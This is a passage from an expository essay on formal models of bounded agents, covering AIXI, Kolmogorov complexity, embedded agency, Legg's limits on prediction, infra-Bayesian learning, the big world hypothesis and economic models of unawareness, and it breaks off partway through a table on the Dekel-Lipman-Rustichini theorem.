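# Bounded Agents: Limits on Description, Resolution and Self-Knowledge in Formal Models of Intelligence

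## Bounded and unbounded models of an agent

A formal model of an agent is a mathematical description of something that receives information and chooses actions. Economists use such models for buyers and firms, statisticians for estimators, computer scientists for learning programs, and philosophers for ideally rational people. In most classic models, the agent is unbounded. It has as much memory and computing time as it needs, can list every way the world might be, and stands outside the world it reasons about. A bounded model sets specific finite limits on the agent's memory, computing time and number of possible observations. Work on bounded models goes back at least to Herbert Simon's writing on bounded rationality in the 1950s. It is still unclear whether a bounded model can be coherent in its own right or is only a defective version of an unbounded one. It is also unclear what a bounded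 agent could justifiably claim to know about the world and itself.

### The agent with no limits

The unbounded agent of decision theory is Bayesian. It starts with a complete list of hypotheses, or possible worlds, and gives each one a prior probability. When evidence $e$ arrives, it multiplies the probability of each hypothesis $h$ by $P(e \mid h)$, the probability of that evidence if $h$ is true, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Then it picks the action with the best average outcome. The list never grows, so learning only moves probability among hypotheses that were on it from the start.

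Standard models of knowledge also describe an unbounded agent. In epistemic logic, an agent knows a sentence when the sentence is true in every world the agent considers possible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemic Logic*). If $\varphi$ is true in all those worlds and $\psi$ follows logically from $\varphi$, then $\psi$ is true in all of them too, so the agent knows $\psi$. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, including every theorem of logic. This assumption is called logical omniscience.

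Leonard Savage, whose axioms are the usual foundation for the Bayesian agent, recognized this difficulty. Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, quotes his example of a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of π. Because the digit follows from the definition of π, a person who obeys the axioms must compute it, even if the computation costs more than the bet could win. Savage also held that his theory was valid only in a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the distinction with two proverbs he used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, while in a large one there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them.

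### AIXI and Kolmogorov complexity

The most complete version of the unbounded agent is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

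The equation is easiest to read from the right. $q$ is a program that represents one way the environment could work. $U$ is a universal computer, which can run any program. Given $q$ and the actions $a_1 \ldots a_m$, it prints the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ that this environment would send back. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the observations and rewards in the equation, including those already received, so a program is permanently excluded after its first wrong output. $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The square bracket contains the total reward from the present cycle $k$ to the last cycle $m$. The alternating sums and maxima average over what the environment might send next and choose the best action at each later step, much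 as a chess program alternates between its opponent's moves and its own. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action $a_k$ with the highest result.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simple ones more weight. Nobody can run AIXI, which Hutter calls its major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003). It is only limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but we can never tell whether it has settled yet.

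Unlimited computation also doesn't determine which prior an agent should use, and the prior affects how the agent acts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which makes the agent strongly convinced that departing from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. The agent may therefore never depart from the policy and learn that this belief is wrong.

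The weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$ rests on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ and halts. A million zeros have a low complexity because "print 0 a million times" is short. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity near a million bits, because there are too few short programs to describe most strings. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ bits and only $2^n - 1$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so at least one string has no shorter description, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. $K(x)$ depends on the programming language, but *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard result that changing the language shifts it by at most a constant that is the same for all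 strings.

No program computes $K$ for every string. If one did, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds some enormous number $N$. The second program would contain only the first program, a loop and the digits of $N$, so for a large enough $N$ it would be far shorter than $N$ bits. Yet it would print a string that no program of $N$ bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. For a finite machine, $K$ can be computed by running through all the programs, but Lewandowski and colleagues point out that this takes more resources than the machine has. A finite agent therefore cannot compute the exact complexity of its own behaviour.

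### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to explain what goes wrong when an agent is part of the world. Alexei plays a video game by watching the screen and pressing buttons. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. AIXI is a formal theory of an agent like Alexei. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same material as everything around her.

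The survey derives four groups of open problems from these four features: how Emmy can compare actions when her choice is itself a fact about the world, how she can model a world too large for her to represent in full, how she can build or become a smarter successor that keeps her goals, and how she can prevent parts of herself from pursuing their own goals.

Every theory idealises, and Demski and Garrabrant accept that nobody expects to run AIXI. They object that it defines rationality using an agent much bigger than its environment, while embedded agents face problems "different in kind" from the one AIXI solves. A good approximation to Alexei might therefore still not be a theory of Emmy. The survey is informal and does not prove this in general, but two of its arguments give it considerable support.

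The first concerns realizability, the condition that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses and has a prior probability above zero. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Without it, an agent's beliefs may never settle, however much data it sees. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the coin lands heads two times in three or one time in three, and starts at even odds. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis and each tail halves them, so after $H$ heads and $T$ tails the odds are $2^{H-T}$. Because the coin is fair, $H-T$ keeps returning to zero and makes ever larger excursions on both sides. The agent becomes almost certain of the first hypothesis, later almost certain of the second, and keeps switching forever.

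Demski and Garrabrant list this oscillation among the possible failures, together with miscalibrated probabilities and bad estimates of averages, hidden variables and causes. They also note that a Bayesian mixture still gives any evidence at least $\pi(h)$ times the probability that hypothesis $h$ gave it, where $\pi(h)$ is the prior of $h$. Its total log loss therefore never exceeds that of $h$ by more than $\log_2 (1/\pi(h))$ bits. For the coin, this bound is one bit over any number of tosses. The agent predicts about as well as the better of its two wrong hypotheses, but its beliefs about which one is true are unreliable. AIXI has the same guarantee for its predictions relative to every computable predictor, but the known optimality results for its actions assume realizability. A world containing AIXI is not among AIXI's hypotheses, since AIXI is not computable.

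*Embedded World-Models*, a web version of one part of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey, acknowledges that an agent smaller than its world might know the exact physics and starting conditions but be able to work out only a rough idea of the consequences. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells, is an example. Each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours, so the complete law is a table of $2^9 = 512$ bits. The grid can nevertheless simulate any computer. An agent with a few hundred bytes of memory could store the law exactly and still be unable to predict almost anything that happens in the grid.

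The second argument is the diagonal argument, which proves a predictor wrong by constructing a case that does the opposite of what it predicts. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the builders of an unfinished road will see a map of it and build the road differently, so no mapmaker, however clever, can draw a correct map.

In general, let $p$ be any rule that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Define a sequence by $x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 \ldots x_n)$, so that $p$ is wrong at every step. If $p$ predicts that the first bit will be 0 and that each later bit will repeat the last one, the sequence that defeats it is the simple alternation 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on. If $p$ is computable, so is the sequence, because a program can generate it by running $p$ and flipping each prediction. Hence no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, and AIXI, which can, must be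 uncomputable.

The construction works only if the thing being predicted has access to the prediction or to a copy of the predictor, so it fails against a predictor sealed off from what it predicts. A predictor that may answer in probabilities is also less vulnerable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent cannot exploit a player who chooses each move with probability 1/3, even if the opponent knows those probabilities.

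### Bounded agents defined

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, supply an exact definition. A bounded agent has a finite set $S$ of internal states, one of which, $s_0$, is the starting state. It has an update rule $u$, which takes the current state and the new observation to the next state, and a policy $\pi$, which takes the state to an action (or to probabilities over actions). At each time $t$:

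$$s_t = u(s_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

Their own update rule also takes the last action as an input. Leaving it out loses no information when the policy is deterministic, since the state then fixes the action. An agent that chooses its actions at random would need the input to keep track of what it chose.

"State" covers everything inside the agent that can change, including learned parameters. The size of the agent is its number of states, so an agent with $n$ bits of memory has $2^n$ states. A neural network with a billion 16-bit weights has $2^{16{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ settings, a very large but finite number. Abel and colleagues hold that the definition covers every agent anyone had implemented when they wrote, provided the agent has no source of random bits.

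Other fields use nearly the same model. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) surveys estimators that must compress an endless stream of data into a fixed number of memory states. The economic model in *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) has a decision maker with a fixed number of memory states who can move between them at random.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) uses a small controller to show that internal states are more than labels for actions. The environment is a single hidden bit with a noisy sensor, and the controller can either reset the bit to a fair coin flip or hold it. In state α it resets the bit. In state β it holds the bit, then resets it if the sensor reads 0 or moves to state γ if the sensor reads 1. In γ it holds the bit once more and then resets it. β and γ produce the same action, but the controller needs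 both because they differ in what follows.

### A robot on eight cells

A robot moves along a track of eight cells, numbered 1 to 8 from the left. At each step it can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is. If it tries to move past either end of the track, it stays where it is. Its one-bit sensor shows whether it is in the left half (cells 1 to 4) or the right half (cells 5 to 8). Its memory is two bits, so it has four internal states, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

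The robot and track together have $8 \times 4 = 32$ states, so an outside observer needs five bits to specify the current one. The robot has only two bits of memory, so it can distinguish only four classes of joint states. Each class contains eight states that have the same memory but different cells. The robot's actions depend only on which class it is in.

Here is a program for the robot, which starts in memory state $a$. At each step it reads the sensor, moves to the next memory state, and performs that state's action.

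| Memory state | Next state if the sensor reads "left" | Next state if the sensor reads "right" | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | $a$ | $b$ | move right |
| $b$ | $a$ | $c$ | move right |
| $c$ | $a$ | $d$ | move right |
| $d$ | $a$ | $d$ | stay |

Suppose the robot starts somewhere in the left half. It drives right in state $a$ until the sensor changes in cell 5. It switches to $b$ there, to $c$ in cell 6, and to $d$ in cell 7, where it parks. Only seven of the 32 joint states occur. In three of them the memory state identifies a single cell, which the sensor alone can never do. Memory doesn't distinguish the four cells in the left half, because they share the state $a$.

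If the robot starts in cell 8 instead, the sensor reads "right" immediately, so the robot enters state $b$, pushes against the end of the track, passes through $c$ and ends in $d$. State $d$ no longer means cell 7, yet the robot's memory is the same in both cases. A fifth state would fix this program. The robot would start in that state, drive left while the sensor reads "right", and then enter $a$. With only four states, interpreting $d$ as cell 7 depends on an assumption about the start that the robot does not have enough memory to check.

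The number of internal states an agent has can understate what it can do, because the world may store information for it. Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026), in *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, trained simple learning programs to find a goal on a 13 × 13 grid. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action and the shortest path visible on the floor earned more reward than one of the same design with 64 weights and no path. A chalk mark on cell 7 could similarly reduce the memory needed by the robot, but only if the robot had a sensor that detects chalk.

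### Three limits, and what an unbounded claim is

A description limit is a bound on the models an agent can hold. Each model needs a different internal state, so an agent with $|S|$ states can hold at most $|S|$ models, whatever they are about. Lewandowski and colleagues prove a version of this for an agent that runs as a finite machine inside a universal environment such as the Game of Life. They show that, for an agent of any size, there are sequences of inputs and outputs that it cannot realise, so enlarging the agent moves the limit but does not remove it.

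Resolution is how finely an agent can tell states of the world apart. If two histories leave the agent in the same internal state, it will treat them alike from then on, because $u$ and $\pi$ depend on the history only through that state. The input channel also limits resolution. *Building the Observer into the System* (Fields, 2014) models an observer as a finite system that exchanges finite strings of bits with the world, and uses "resolution" for the length of those strings. A string of $n$ bits can distinguish at most $2^n$ cases. Fields derives this finiteness from the energy needed to record one bit, which is at least about $3 \times 10^{-21}$ joules at body temperature. A finite supply of energy can therefore record only a finite number of bits.

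Limited memory can also restrict an agent's self-knowledge. The robot's update table has eight entries of two bits, and its four actions take two bits each, for a total of 24 bits. Its memory holds only two bits. Any table of this kind is larger than the memory of the agent it describes, so MIRI's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head is right for such tables. But a table is the longest way to write down a program, and a large agent with a regular structure may have a description much shorter than its memory. The bit count therefore doesn't show that no agent can store its own description. Predicting its own decisions is a separate difficulty, because the diagonal argument is a problem for agents of every size.

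None of these limits depends on time. The definition allows $u$ to be any function, and the robot would have the same four states even if each update took a century. An infinitely fast computer with the one-bit sensor still could not tell from its first reading which of four cells it was in. The Game of Life is the reverse case, where the model is exact but there is no time to use it. Real agents are not logically omniscient because their computation is limited, and a model that includes this limit must also state how many steps $u$ and $\pi$ may take. Finding the best program for a given machine is then the problem of bounded optimality, the subject of *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) lists three physical bounds on any agent: memory, computation and bandwidth. The list reasonably omits self-knowledge, which is not a resource. Self-knowledge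 is limited partly by lack of memory and partly for a reason that no amount of memory would remove.

An unbounded claim is one that an agent could justify only if some resource of its own were unlimited. This is a working definition, not an established term. One example is "I have considered every possibility", which requires a complete list of possibilities, but the robot's program has no provision for a start in cell 8. Another is "My model is exact", which requires that states of the world with relevant differences never look the same to the agent, but $d$ looks the same in cells 7 and 8. A third is "I know what I will decide", when the speaker has not yet worked out the decision and the world may react to the forecast.

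Such claims can be true. A robot that started in the left half is in cell 7 when it reaches $d$, but it lacks the means to justify the claim. Whether an agent can justify a claim depends on the subject as well as the words. A program that has searched the whole of noughts and crosses can justify saying that it has considered every possibility, but justifying the same claim about chess would take far more memory and time than any existing machine has.

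## Limits on description: how much of a world a finite agent can model

An agent with $b$ bits of memory can distinguish at most $2^b$ cases. A world of a million cells, each black or white, has $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible configurations, while an agent with 20 bits of memory has only 1,048,576 states. The agent must therefore group vast numbers of configurations together, and it lacks an exact description of almost all of them.

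One objection is that the actual world may be among the few that the agent can describe. Suppose the million cells form a chessboard. One rule covers all of them: a cell is black if its row and column numbers add up to an even number. The same rule would cover a trillion cells. The objection succeeds against the counting argument alone, because counting limits how many worlds an agent can tell apart but not how large any one of them can be.

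Demski and Garrabrant argue that Emmy can't store even one valid hypothesis about her environment because she is smaller than it. They are right if a hypothesis is a cell-by-cell map, since a complete map would have to include Emmy and the map she carries. But the inference fails if a hypothesis is a program that generates the world. For example, the 512-bit table for the Game of Life and an easily described starting pattern could generate a grid containing an agent with billions of bits of memory, enough to store both the table and the description of the pattern.

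A claim about what an agent cannot describe therefore has to specify which resource runs out. A short program can compute the digits of π, so the limit there is memory rather than program length. An agent with $b$ bits of memory and no input must return to an earlier state within $2^b$ steps and repeat itself from then on, but the digits of π never settle into a repeating pattern. An agent with 20 bits of memory will therefore eventually fail to produce the correct digits, whatever its program. An agent with enough memory to compute a very remote digit may still lack the time to do so.

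### Legg's bounds on prediction

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, limits program length but not computing time, storage or data. A predictor is a program that takes the first bits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes, even if nobody can tell when it has made the last. The sequences are all computable, and $K(\omega)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the infinite sequence $\omega$. Legg's bounds hold up to a constant $c$ that depends on the programming language but not on the sequence or predictor.

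Predicting a single sequence is easy if some program prints it. A few extra instructions turn that program into a predictor by counting the bits seen so far, running the program until it prints the next bit, and returning that bit. Finding one predictor that works for many sequences is hard.

The diagonal argument already shows that every predictor $p$ fails on the sequence whose bits are the opposite of its predictions. Legg's Lemma 3.3 adds a measurement of that sequence. To print it, a program needs only a copy of $p$ and a short loop that runs $p$ and flips each answer, so

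$$K(\omega) < K(p) + c.$$

If the loop takes 200 bits, a 10,000-bit predictor gets every bit wrong on some sequence that a 10,200-bit program can generate. Making the predictor probabilistic helps very little. The loop can estimate how likely $p$ is to predict 0 or 1 at each step and print the less likely value, so $p$ does no better than tossing a coin.

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence, but Lemma 4.2 shows that for every $n$, a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Legg's predictor contains the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have each printed $k+1$ bits. It discards any of these whose first $k$ bits differ from the data, and predicts the next bit printed by the first remaining program in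 a fixed order. Early on, some of the $h$ fastest programs may be ones that later stop printing. Once $k$ is large enough, only programs that print forever can produce $k+1$ bits, and only those that print the true sequence match the data. Without $h$, the predictor would have no way to determine when to stop waiting for a program that may never print another bit.

The number $h$ is below $2^{n+1}$, so writing it down takes at most $n+1$ bits, plus about $2\log_2 n$ bits to mark where it ends. For $n = 1{,}000{,}000$, marking the end takes about 40 bits, and the whole predictor takes about 1,000,041 bits plus a constant.

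Theorem 4.3 shows that a predictor $p$ that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$ cannot be much shorter than $n$ bits. By Lemma 3.3, $p$ fails on some sequence of complexity below $K(p) + c$. That sequence must have complexity above $n$, so $K(p) > n - c$. When $n$ is a million bits, Legg's upper and lower bounds differ by about 40 bits plus the constants. No short program can compute $h$, because it would give us a predictor shorter than the theorem allows.

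These results repair the counting argument by identifying the limiting resource as the combined size of the agent's program and stored data. If that size is a million bits, the agent can't learn every sequence of complexity up to two million bits (assuming that $c$ is far smaller than a million), and neither a faster processor nor more data to learn from would change this.

### Complex sequences that are easy to predict

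Theorem 4.3 is about whole classes of sequences. A simple predictor can still learn individual sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence of two million random bits followed by zeros forever almost certainly has a complexity close to two million bits, but a predictor that always predicts 0 makes about a million mistakes on it and then no more. A slightly longer program that looks for repetition can learn any sequence that repeats one block forever, however long and random the block, if it has enough memory to store the block.

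Other sequences do need a long predictor. Legg constructs one using a program that runs every predictor shorter than $n$ bits and follows whichever has made the fewest mistakes so far. Each term of the sequence differs from the program's prediction, so each of these short predictors must keep making mistakes.

Sequences of this kind are very slow to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps for all $n$ beyond some point. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each and follows the first one that fits the data. By the hundredth bit this can take $2^{202}$ steps, or about $6 \times 10^{60}$.

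This matters for applying the theorem to an agent in a physical world. If the world's regularities can be computed at any reasonable speed, a short program could in principle learn them all, and the agent's obstacle is time. Legg notes that restricting only the generator's computing time makes the problem trivial in the limit. He suggests restricting both the generator and the predictor, and asking how quickly the predictor learns. One way to do this is to use time-bounded measures of information, which count only the structure an observer can find in the time it has.

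Legg's last theorem shows that a consistent system of axioms that can express statements of the form "$p$ learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$" proves none of them beyond some value of $n$, although infinitely many are true. If the system did prove one, a short program could search through all proofs until it found that one, and print the predictor named in it. The program would contain only the axioms, some fixed code and the number $n$, which takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits. But the predictor has no description much shorter than $n$ bits, so for large $n$ this is a contradiction. Legg puts the threshold at around $n = 1{,}000$ for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

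An agent could therefore have a predictor that learns everything up to complexity 1,000,000, even if neither the agent nor its designer can prove that it does. Legg infers that mathematics cannot be used to discover extremely powerful learning algorithms, but that seems to me too strong a reading of his theorem.

The theorem rules out proofs of one very strong property. His own short predictor for quickly computable sequences provably has a weaker property, and its only real defect is that it is far too slow to use.

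### When the true world is not among the hypotheses

An agent that can't describe its world exactly still has to predict and act. The log-loss bound for Bayesian agents holds whether or not the truth is among the agent's hypotheses (realizability), but it guarantees good predictions only if it is. In that case, the agent's total excess loss over a predictor that knows the truth stays finite, so the average excess per prediction shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, the bound only limits the agent's loss relative to its best hypothesis, which may never predict well.

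An agent has two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads two times in three or one time in three. Both are wrong, because the tosses strictly alternate between heads and tails. After 1,000 tosses the agent's log loss is about 1,085 bits, within one bit of the loss of its better hypothesis. Guessing at even odds would have given a loss of 1,000 bits, and an agent that learned the pattern would have lost almost nothing.

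Decisions can suffer more than predictions, because an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent can become confident in false hypotheses and that its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best policy, can grow without bound.

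One remedy is to include the true world among the agent's hypotheses. Reflective oracles do this for some worlds that contain other agents. Infra-Bayesianism instead requires only that the agent have a correct partial description of the world. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, writing as Diffractor and Vanessa, introduced it in 2020 in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. An agent may be able to describe some property of a world that is far too complex for it to describe in full. Their example is a sequence in which every other bit is 0. The matching hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which those bits are 0, whatever probabilities they give to the remaining bits.

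The agent doesn't assign probabilities to the members of the set, because it has no basis for them. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent values each policy by its lowest expected reward under any member of the set, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. Suppose it can bet on each bit, winning 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or decline to bet. On the bits that the hypothesis fixes, it bets on 0 and wins. On the others, no bet guarantees more than the 0 points it gets by declining. If the hypothesis fixes half of 100 bits, the agent is guaranteed 50 points even though it has no model of the other half.

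Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot-machine arms. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may change both probabilities at every step. The first arm guarantees an average of at least 0.3 and the second at least 0.4, so the infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second. It does so even if the first arm has been paying better, because the mechanism could lower that arm's probability once the agent switches. A Bayesian agent needs a prior over the intervals before it can act. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would also favour the second arm, so the two methods can lead to the same choice, though they differ in what they guarantee.

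The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a long tradition of using sets of probabilities, which are much older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Appel's addition concerns learning. In their example, an agent sees how a fair coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". In a world called COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which world it is in. If the coin lands tails, it should say "tails", which earns 1 in COPY and doesn't affect its reward in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the average reward for each answer it might plan to give if the coin lands heads.

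| Planned answer if the coin lands heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The better plan is to say "tails". If the coin then lands heads and the agent considers only the rewards still available, each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. The worst cases are equal, so the agent has no reason left to follow the plan. Kosoy and Appel avoid this by having the agent keep track of the expected reward from the branch that didn't happen, which is 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding it back restores the figures in the table.

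Each member of the set therefore has two parts, a scaled probability distribution $\lambda\mu$ and a constant $b$, and gives a reward function $f$ the value $\lambda \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$. When the agent observes $L$, it makes the change

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b) \mapsto (\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\mu((1-L)f)).$$

The first part keeps only the histories that fit the observation. The second adds the expected reward from the histories that the observation ruled out. A final rescaling corresponds to making probabilities sum to 1. If the set starts with a single ordinary distribution, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

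Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent, which they describe as the first working agent of its kind, and their experiments show that its caution increases regret when most worlds are safe. The agent chooses between two arms, one that gives a reward 70 per cent of the time and one that does so 30 per cent of the time, but in risky worlds the better arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000 points. When 99 per cent of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4 per cent and a median regret of 9.6, exactly the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that began 99 per cent sure of safety had a catastrophe rate of 65 per cent and a median regret of about 610. When 99 per cent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times, while the Bayesian agent's was 0.4.

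This experiment tests a bad prior. The Bayesian agent gave the risky worlds a probability of 1 per cent, so the truth was among its hypotheses. The infra-Bayesian agent's set also included the possibility of a trap, which an agent without the concept of a trap could not have included.

Infra-Bayesianism thus weakens realizability but still requires the true world to belong to the set. If the second arm in the earlier example really pays off 20 per cent of the time, the guarantee of 0.4 is false. The agent can widen its intervals to be safe, but if both run from 0 to 1, each arm guarantees 0 and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how much an agent loses while learning when each of its hypotheses is a set of distributions. Its bounds depend on how much regret a hypothesis can cause while remaining hard to distinguish from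 a reference model.

### The big world hypothesis

Under Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis, learning agents normally lack the capacity to represent their world fully. The Canadian AI institute Amii (2023), summarising an early version for a seminar by Javed, wrote that for many problems the world is multiple orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which cannot represent the optimal policy or the optimal value function (the expected future reward from each situation). This claim is empirical, and noughts and crosses is an obvious exception. The accompanying practical advice is to keep adjusting an approximate solution to current circumstances, since the agent has no room for one that is right everywhere.

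In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) objected that existing tests of continual learning rely on unnatural changes in the data and don't reflect how much larger the world is than the agent. They proposed that in a better test, the agent's finite capacity should limit its performance, and an agent that stops learning should do worse than one that continues.

Wen, Precup and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning*, worked out the cost of limited memory exactly for a simple case. The agent tracks a hidden number that drifts at random, using noisy observations. Its memory may retain at most $B$ units of information, on average, about everything it has observed. In the long run the smallest possible mean squared error is

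$$M + e^{-2B}(\Sigma - M),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the error with no memory of the observations and $M$ is the error with unlimited memory. Because the formula uses natural logarithms, one bit is about 0.69 units, and each extra bit divides the avoidable part of the error by four. In one of their settings, the hidden number keeps 95 per cent of its value at each step, and both the drift and the observation noise have variance 1. The formula then gives these errors:

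| Retained information | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 10.26 |
| 1 bit | 3.02 |
| 2 bits | 1.21 |
| 3 bits | 0.76 |
| unlimited | 0.61 |

A few bits are nearly enough here, but an agent with many quantities to track must divide its memory among them. Suppose the agent has two bits, and a second, independent number has an avoidable error of only 0.5. The agent should use both bits on the first number and remember nothing about the second, because even then the first number's avoidable error is about 0.6, which is still the larger of the two. Wen and colleagues assume that the agent already knows the exact laws of drift and noise. The truth is therefore among its hypotheses, and it does better to ignore part of the world only because its memory is limited.

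Limited memory can also cause losses that never stop accumulating. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) considers an agent with $K$ memory states and $A$ possible actions over $T$ decisions, and derives a lower bound on its worst-case regret of order

$$T\epsilon^*(K) + \sqrt{AKT}.$$

Here $\epsilon^*(K)$ is the smallest worst-case loss per decision that $K$ states allow. The second term is the loss from having to learn what to do in each state, and it shrinks per decision as $T$ grows. The first term doesn't shrink, so more experience can't make up for having too few states. If the agent needs to distinguish at most $K$ situations to choose its actions, then $\epsilon^*(K)$ is zero, however much more detail the world contains.

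Lewandowski and colleagues try to derive the need for continual learning from the fact that the agent is part of its world. They propose a goal called interactivity, which is the complexity of the agent's future behaviour minus the complexity of that behaviour given the past. Interactivity is high when behaviour is complex but predictable from the past. They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal does worse if it stops learning. In their experiments, an agent that observed only its own actions sustained interactivity when its policy was a deep linear network, and did better with more layers. Performance collapsed when the policy was a comparable nonlinear network.

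The second of those proofs depends heavily on the goal. The practical version of interactivity measures how much better a predictor does when it keeps learning than when it is frozen, so an agent whose predictor stops learning scores zero by definition. For ordinary rewards, the conclusion doesn't follow from the agent's size alone. If the robot on the eight-cell track always starts in the left half and is rewarded only for parking in cell 7, its fixed four-state program is optimal, however large the world beyond the track is.

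## Limits on awareness: modelling an agent that lacks a concept

A finite agent can lack concepts as well as memory. A doctor in 1948, for example, could be unsure whether a patient had tuberculosis, but she could not be unsure in the same way about AIDS, because she had no idea that such a disease might exist. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

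Economists usually model knowledge with a set $\Omega$ of possible states of the world. An event is a set of states. For each state $w$, the set $P(w)$ contains the states the agent considers possible when the true state is $w$. As in epistemic logic, the agent knows an event $E$ at $w$ if every state in $P(w)$ is in $E$, and $K(E)$ is the set of states at which it knows $E$. (Here $K$ stands for knowledge, not Kolmogorov complexity.) If the sets $P(w)$ divide $\Omega$ into separate cells, an agent that doesn't know something always knows that it doesn't. This doesn't fit the doctor, so economists tried sets $P(w)$ that overlap.

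Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (1998) tests this idea on a Sherlock Holmes story. In state $a$, a man breaks in and the dog barks. In state $b$, a strange dog gets in and the cat howls. In state $c$, nobody comes and the night is silent. Watson works out what happened when he hears a noise but infers nothing from silence, so the states he considers possible are $P(a)=\{a\}$, $P(b)=\{b\}$ and $P(c)=\{a,b,c\}$.

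Watson knows $\{a\}$, the event that a man broke in, only at $a$. The event that he doesn't know it is therefore $\{b,c\}$, which he knows only at $b$. On a silent night, $c$, he doesn't know that a man broke in, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. This looks like unawareness, and it occurs only at $c$, so the event "Watson is unaware of $\{a\}$" is $\{c\}$. Watson never knows $\{c\}$, but in every state he knows that he doesn't know it. In the model, he is therefore aware of $\{c\}$, the event that he is unaware of the break-in.

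### The Dekel-Lipman-Rustichini theorem

Let $U(E)$ be the set of states at which the agent is unaware of $E$, and $\neg E$ the set of states outside $E$. Dekel and colleagues leave $U$ undefined and require it to satisfy three conditions for every event $E$.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | An agent unaware of $E$ doesn't know $E$, and doesn't know that it doesn't know $E$ | $U(E) \subseteq \neg K(E) \cap \neg K(\neg K(E))$ |
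| KU introspection | An agent never knows that it is unaware of $E$ | $K(U(E)) = \emptyset$ |
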